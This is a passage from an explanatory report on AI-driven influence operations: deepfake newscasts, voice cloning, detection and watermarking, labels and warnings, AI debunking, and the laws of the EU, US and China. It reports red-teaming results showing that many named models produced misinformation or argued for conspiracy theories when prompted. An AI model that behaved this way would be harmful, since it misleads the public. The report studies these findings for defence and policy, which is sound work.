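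Operators also imitate real broadcasters. In January 2026, a pro-Russian Telegram channel with 34,861 subscribers posted doctored Euronews reports, some with AI copies of the reporters' voices. *Euronews journalists' voices stolen in fake anti-Ukraine videos* (Paternoster and Thomas, 2026) describes one about a deadly bar fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. Someone had added about 15 seconds to a genuine report to blame a Ukrainian refugee for the fire. One picture came from a 2019 gas explosion in Poland, and the voice mispronounced the bar's name. Euronews could expose the fake by comparing it with the original report and the reporter's real voice.

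Fake reports are commonly published under the names of real news brands. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) cites NewsGuard's count of at least 906 such fakes between March 2023 and September 2026, though not all were videos or involved AI. In July 2026, a fake edition of a Euronews programme, with an AI-generated voice, claimed that $11 million had gone to the parents of Ukraine's president, and it drew millions of views.

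Live video calls are the hardest form to check because the target has to judge whether the caller is real while talking to them. In September 2024, US Senator Ben Cardin joined a Zoom call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call after the caller asked politically loaded questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. A better-known fraud, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, is weaker evidence of live face-swapping because Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance.

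### How well people do

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. They had 300 listeners judge short clips, one at a time, as real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech.

Another 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices were AI-made. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, but typically made that mistake with two similar-sounding real people only about 11% of the time. The clones had therefore captured what made each voice recognisable. The listeners didn't know any of the speakers, and a close friend might notice more.

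These results are somewhat worse than earlier ones. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies, with 529 and more than 1,200 listeners, that both found 73% accuracy on older synthetic speech. Better cloning probably explains part of the difference, although the tests also used different clips. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews research in which native speakers did better in their own language and training sessions could help, but an education in computing made no difference.

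Some small studies report much worse results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam-call openings to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. But the human clips came from just two speakers reading scripted hesitations such as "um", which can easily sound artificial. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic, and they did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech.

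The largest of these recent video tests is *Sure Enough to Share?* by Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026). In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 short silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They correctly classified 62.5% of the clips as real or AI-made. On average, they had predicted their score almost exactly, but they overrated themselves compared with other people. Those who were too sure about individual clips were also more willing to share them.

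How a video is made also affects how easily it can be detected. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people, who were right 60% of the time overall.

| Type of clip | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| AI animation of a still image | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| Real footage that AI extended beyond the edges of the frame | 49% |
| Video made entirely from a text description | 43% |

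Each AI type was represented by only six clips, so one unusually good or bad clip could shift these figures noticeably. Neither experiment used newsreaders or politicians. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people recognised fabricated political speeches with at least 80% accuracy, probably because viewers know how a famous politician talks. Viewers have no real person's voice or manner to compare with an invented presenter's.

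### Why detectors fail on files from the internet

Most detection software works like the trained text classifiers, but learns from recordings. It picks up traces such as a seam around a swapped face, flicker between frames, lips that don't match the sound, or unusual frequency patterns in a voice. It then gives each new file a score.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

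Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. After such a loss, a detector that scored close to 1 in the laboratory would do no better than guessing. The collection is two years old, and both detectors and generators have improved since, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but the causes of the drop remain.

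One cause is that detectors learn patterns specific to particular generators. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes Celeb-DF, a widely used dataset containing 5,639 fakes, all made by swapping celebrities' faces. A detector trained to find the seam around a swapped face will find none in a presenter generated entirely by AI.

Platforms also compress and resize videos when people upload them, which can blur the traces a detector needs. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which both unfamiliar generators and this kind of processing lowered the accuracy of image detectors. People alter videos further when they add captions and music or film a screen with a phone. An operator can also degrade a clip on purpose, and viewers may not be suspicious because they are used to blurry footage.

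Detection is also difficult when much of a file is genuine, as in the doctored Crans-Montana report. Some of the deception in that report came from an old photograph and false captions. A detector that gives the whole file one score could miss 15 seconds of synthetic speech, and one that looks only for AI would correctly find none in the photograph.

Barrington and colleagues note that most detectors work on finished recordings and can't yet check a phone or video call as it happens. Screening every call would also mean listening to everyone's conversations. On a platform with millions of genuine videos, detectors would raise many false alarms, just as they do with text.

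### Signed records and hidden watermarks

Instead of looking for traces of AI, a company can mark a file when it makes it. Provenance data is a signed record, attached to a file, of how and by whom it was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works like this:

1. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes a record of what it did, such as "made with generative AI".
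2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture or sound, and puts it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company that made the device or program.
4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry.
5. A platform or a viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If both match, nobody has changed the file since the last signature.

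A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but the record can still mislead. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, and the camera would correctly record that it had filmed something. The signing process can also fail, as it did in 2025, when Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign an image it hadn't taken.

A watermark for sound or video is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID changes the pixels or the sound wave by amounts too small for people to notice. Google trained a second model to recognise the pattern, and people can upload a file to have it checked. Sarfraz and colleagues note that Google's video generator Veo 3 adds these marks.

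| | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds it | Makers of cameras, editing programs and AI generators that support the standard | Google, and other companies that adopt the system |
| Who can read it | Anyone with compatible software | Anyone with access to a SynthID detector |
| After a platform compresses the file | Lost, unless the platform deliberately keeps it | Usually still readable |
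| After someone films the screen | Lost | Sometimes still readable |
| If the operator uses an open model without marking | Never there | Never there |

Platforms often drop the signed record when they convert an upload to their own format. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a C2PA record to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to open. Some services may have improved since. Watermarks survive conversion better, but researchers have removed them from images by adding noise and having another AI model redraw the picture.

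An operator who runs an open model can leave the mark out, as with text. Ordinary phone calls carry only sound, so a signed record can't travel with a cloned voice.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips about a war are AI-made. Half of the fakes come from generators that add a mark, and the mark survives uploading in half of those cases. A check would then identify 25 fakes. Among the other 975 clips, 75 would still be fake:

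chance that an unmarked clip is fake = 75 ÷ 975 ≈ 7.7%

It was 10% before the check, so the viewer has learned very little from the missing mark. They learn even less about an influence operation, because a careful operator will choose tools that leave no mark. A missing C2PA record doesn't suggest that a clip is fake either, since most cameras and phones in use don't sign their recordings.

When present, marks can still expose careless operators, and a broadcaster that signs all its reports lets journalists quickly check a suspicious copy. But viewers may make little use of marks. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, labels about a recording's origin had no clear overall effect on how accurately people found the synthetic parts.

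### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Deepfakes also give people an excuse to deny genuine recordings. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-made. The photograph was real, and other people had filmed the same crowd.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether such denials work, from five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When people read about a politician's scandal, a false claim that the story was misinformation won back some support for the politician. The same claim had little effect when people saw the scandal on video. But the experiments finished before realistic video generators reached the public, so false denials may now work better against video.

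People can mistake real recordings for fakes. Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues labelled real clips as AI 36% of the time, and about half the time when the clips showed nature. Listeners in Barrington's experiment mistook about a third of real voices for AI. Both groups knew they were looking for AI, so these figures probably overstate how suspicious people are in ordinary life. They do show that if a politician falsely called a real recording a deepfake, many viewers would be unable to rule it out.

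Repeated fakes could make this worse. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body, says Russia is using AI to copy well-known journalists. Its acting head warned that some viewers never see the correction and may begin to doubt the journalists' real appearances, according to InternetUA's *Росія використовує ШІ-копії відомих журналісток для поширення дезінформації* (2026). The prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured this effect for these journalists.

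### Are synthetic broadcasts more persuasive?

Video seems only slightly more persuasive than text. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans either a political video or a written version of it. People who watched the video were more likely than those who read the text to believe the events had happened, but their attitudes changed only slightly more. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Their deepfake video convinced many people, but no more than the same story did as a text headline or an audio recording.

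Both studies used older technology, and neither tested a fake news programme. No published experiment seems to compare an AI-made broadcast with the same false story told through ordinary editing. Ordinary editing can be enough to reach a large audience. In 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that her speech sounded slurred, drew millions of views.

A synthetic voice might still help in ways these comparisons miss. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners rated AI voices as more dominant than human ones, and some of them as more trustworthy. These ratings were first impressions of single sentences, so they don't show that the voices would change anyone's opinion. For a fake Euronews report, the logo and a familiar reporter's voice probably matter more than how pleasant the voice sounds.

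A deepfake can also influence people who know it is fake. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports that the video still influenced viewers who were explicitly warned it was a deepfake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar result for a video of a witness accusing someone. The warning made viewers think the video was less reliable, but only partly reduced how guilty they considered the accused.

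## Which defences work, and what do laws and company rules forbid?

Warnings only partly protected people from a deepfake's influence, but they seem to work better in conversations with chatbots. In recent experiments, telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them roughly halved its effect on their opinions. The notice most laws require, which says only that the chatbot is an AI, made no difference. Covert operators won't give either notice, so the remaining defences against them are model refusals, account bans and law enforcement, all of which have large gaps.

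### Warnings and labels

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model that usually argued against their existing view. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Those who read the warning changed their opinions 48% less than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

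The absolute gain was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, partly because the AI had little effect on some topics even without the warning. In the second of the two experiments, also telling some participants which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection. An AI company or a school could therefore use the general warning without knowing anything about a particular operator.

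A warning would do harm if it also made people ignore accurate AI. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 in their study, which could easily be chance, but someone can trust AI in general and still discount a correct answer. The closest evidence is in *Just the Facts*, where Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some believers in conspiracy theories that an AI was about to try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points among those believers, compared with 10.9 among people who weren't told. The gap could be chance, though the experiment could reliably detect a loss only if the notice removed more than half the effect. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, the notice also didn't suggest that the AI might be one-sided.

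*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the bot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

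The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked with an AI. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether labels would work on fake accounts, whose readers usually assume a person is writing.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a policy argument written by GPT-4o. They attributed it to an expert AI or a human expert, or left it unlabelled. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by a statistically insignificant 0.1 points compared with no label. The label also did not affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

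Earlier results were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several studies in which people were more sceptical of content labelled as AI-made. In one of them, the label made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people intended to use the advice.

Campaigns have little reason to disclose their aims voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the bot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A campaign could also lie about its instructions, so the researchers argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The effect of disclosure might fade as people get used to the notices. It might also be larger outside the experiment, because participants had to exchange at least two messages with the bot, while voters who learn its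 purpose can leave.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

AI can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, people named a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-5.2 argued against it. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about unrelated subjects. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the benefit doesn't require a conversation.

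In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it work. Neither halving the length of the AI's replies nor presenting the exchange as a debate made a detectable difference. When they forbade the AI to use evidence and reasoning, the reduction shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. So corrections seem to depend on facts, as political persuasion by AI does.

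The same ability can spread false beliefs. In one of the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The researchers then told the misled participants about the deception, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the researchers had a full record of the deception and corrected it immediately, advantages that the target of a real operation doesn't have.

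AI can help correct conspiracy beliefs within days of an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments from the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Talking with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about these events more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did. One to two months later, some analyses, but not all, also found less belief in other conspiracy theories.

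Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) are more cautious in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They read transcripts from an earlier debunking study and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted, some because they thought the chatbot was gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". The researchers worry that such conversations could strengthen the beliefs of people who resist. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 8 points on average even among people who considered their theory very important, but some of them may still have resisted.

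A public debunking service would also have trouble getting people to talk to it, which is the operators' main problem. Participants in these experiments were paid, and few committed believers are likely to seek out an AI built to debunk their beliefs.

### Refusals and bans

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests for propaganda, but how often the models refuse varies widely. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a test in which software repeatedly tried to get eight models to produce misinformation and other prohibited content.

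| Model | Misinformation attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75% |
| GPT-5 | 17% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.25% |
| Mistral-Medium | 47.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% |
| Huihui AI, an open model with its safeguards removed | 80% |

Removing the safeguards made little difference to misinformation, since two ordinary models scored nearly as high. It mattered much more for other harmful content, where the model without safeguards scored 74.5% and the next highest scored 30.5%. Misinformation is harder to train against, perhaps because a false news story looks much like a true one.

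A low score on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94%, Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.2 in 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 came from the same company as the best performer in the first test. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found that many models that refused to help with a harmful act would still try to persuade someone else to commit it.

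Many requests from people running influence operations give a model no reason to refuse. Translating an article or polishing a staff report is ordinary work, and a short comment about electricity bills is harmless unless it is posted from fifty fake accounts. Companies therefore rely on investigators to review each account's whole history and ban those used for influence operations.

An influence operation can continue after a model refuses to help or a company bans its accounts. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. Operators can keep accounts with several providers, as Politology seems to have done. They can also switch to an open-weight model, which leaves no account for a company to close. Bergmanis-Korāts and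 Chia expect skilled operators to use different models for different tasks.

Bans are still useful because they interrupt operators' work and because the investigations behind them give other companies leads, as when Meta removed activity connected to the Burke Institute. But losing access to the best commercial models may not weaken an operator's arguments much, since a small open model matched a version of GPT-4o in the levers study.

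### What AI companies promise

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. The original version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its process for preparing for severe risks from new models, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025.

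According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Persuasion fits the last condition poorly because it usually works slowly and people can change their minds back. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

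The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on the framework's list of subjects for further research. He had considered covering persuasion one of the first version's strengths. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

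In the *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI pledges not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the newest version leaves these red lines unchanged. But the pledge includes no measurement of how manipulative a model could be.

OpenAI brought persuasion back into its risk planning in May 2026, partly because of European rules. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release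 may work better than testing beforehand. In August 2026, the company said it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes that decision to cybersecurity problems.

Google DeepMind added persuasion to its *Frontier Safety Framework* five months after OpenAI dropped it from its own. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The category remains in version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026. Google DeepMind calls this work exploratory, but it has run experiments with human participants, including the nine manipulation experiments on Gemini.

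OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring. A test before release can measure how well a model argues, but an operation's reach depends on accounts and audiences that don't exist yet. However, OpenAI can monitor only its own services. Google's tests apply before release and could delay a model if Google judged it too dangerous to release. Neither approach offers much protection against a company that wants to steer its own users, because that company runs the tests and the monitoring.

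### European law

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of AI manipulation since 2 February 2025. To establish a breach, an authority has to show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
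4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An AI that courted pensioners and talked them out of their savings would probably meet all four conditions. A slanted assistant that slightly shifted the views of a million users would be much harder to prosecute, because nobody could identify who had changed their vote or what harm followed. An assistant that slanted its answers only by choosing which true facts to present might not count as deceptive. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence agency could run covert personas without breaking the Act.

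The Act's transparency duties are easier to enforce because they require no proof of harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that it is AI-generated. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public must do the same, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

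Covert operators can get around these duties while technically complying with them. If a worker copies a model's replies into Telegram, the target is formally talking with a person. A front organisation that names a human editor might not have to label its articles. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI can still hide its operator's aims.

The EU's regulation on political advertising deals with purpose more directly. Since October 2025, political advertisements have had to carry a label and name their sponsor, and recipients must be told the logic behind any targeting that used their personal data. Regulators have to show that a message is political advertising, which roughly means it comes from a political actor or is designed to influence a vote or legislation. National authorities enforce the rules, and data protection regulators oversee targeting.

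Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but they consider it a better model for AI persuasion than a label that only discloses the use of AI. It would do little about fake accounts, because a regulator has to find out who runs an account before it can fine anyone for hiding the sponsor.

### American law

American rules mostly apply to particular channels or products. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The FCC, state attorneys general and recipients can take action without having to prove that the message was false. The FCC fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

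The 1991 law restricts AI text messages much less. Its limits on automatic dialling cover texts, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they apply only to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns usually text people on voter lists, and a human often sends the first message.

State laws fill some of the gaps.

| Type of state law | What must be proved | Who enforces it | Covert uses it misses |
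|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Someone used a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them and influence a sale or an election | The state attorney general | Campaigns about wars or other issues with no vote attached; text that a person posts |
| Companion chatbot laws in New York (2025) and California (2026) | The operator failed to disclose the AI or lacked the required safeguards on self-harm | The attorney general in New York; injured users, through lawsuits, in California | A companion that admits it is an AI and promotes a party or a product |
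| Political deepfake laws, in more than half of the states by the end of 2025 | Usually, a deceptive depiction of a candidate close to an election, without a label | State officials and, in many states, the candidate | Invented presenters, private messages and ordinary text |

California's bot law comes closest to banning AI personas, but it requires an intent to deceive, which is hard to prove when the account is anonymous, and offenders abroad are nearly impossible to punish. The laws on AI companions mainly address suicide risk and children's safety, so they do little about political influence.

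The deepfake laws also face constitutional challenges, because the First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is false. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws, one requiring large platforms to block deceptive election content and one restricting people from distributing it. The First Amendment would also make it very difficult to ban one-sided AI arguments, however persuasive they became.

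### Chinese law

China has broader rules on labelling than the United States. Since September 2025, services that generate text, images, sound or video have had to add labels that people can notice and hidden markers in the file. Platforms must look for the markers and warn users about suspected AI content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies enforce these rules, and a missing label alone is a violation. A user can ask a service for content without a visible label, but the service must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

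The regulator has also drafted rules for AI that imitates human personality, which it published for comment in December 2025. The draft forbids providers to manipulate users emotionally or lead them into unreasonable decisions, and requires them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It addresses emotional dependence much more directly than the American laws on AI companions do, but its vague wording gives officials wide discretion in a country where the state also censors political speech.

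These rules govern services offered to the public inside China. They don't hinder the "cyber special operations", which apparently relied on privately run models and foreign platforms. The police would also be unlikely to enforce labelling rules against their own campaign.

### Why the US closed its foreign-influence offices

Laws against hidden foreign campaigns also depend on someone finding the campaigns. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. In February that year, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force, citing more pressing priorities and the risk that officials would abuse their powers. Her order also limited criminal charges under foreign-agent registration laws to conduct resembling traditional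 espionage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office in April and accused the office that preceded it of working to censor Americans.

Supporters of the closures argue that when a government office reports posts to platforms, it pressures them to remove lawful speech. Foreign operators often repeat opinions that many Americans sincerely hold, as the Chinese accounts did about data centres, so an office that reports posts based on their message can easily end up reporting citizens' posts too. The Supreme Court heard a case about such pressure in 2024, but ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

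Opponents reply that the closures came just as AI was making foreign operations cheaper. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told reporters that the private sector would now have to help. Companies can replace part of what the offices did, since OpenAI and Meta already share leads. But they can't intercept foreign communications or recruit sources, and intelligence gathered in these ways can settle who is behind an operation, as American intelligence reportedly did for GoLaxy.

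The censorship objection is strongest when officials ask a platform to remove posts. It applies much less when they tell a company that a foreign agency controls a particular account. The government could have stopped requesting removals and kept sharing information about who controls accounts.
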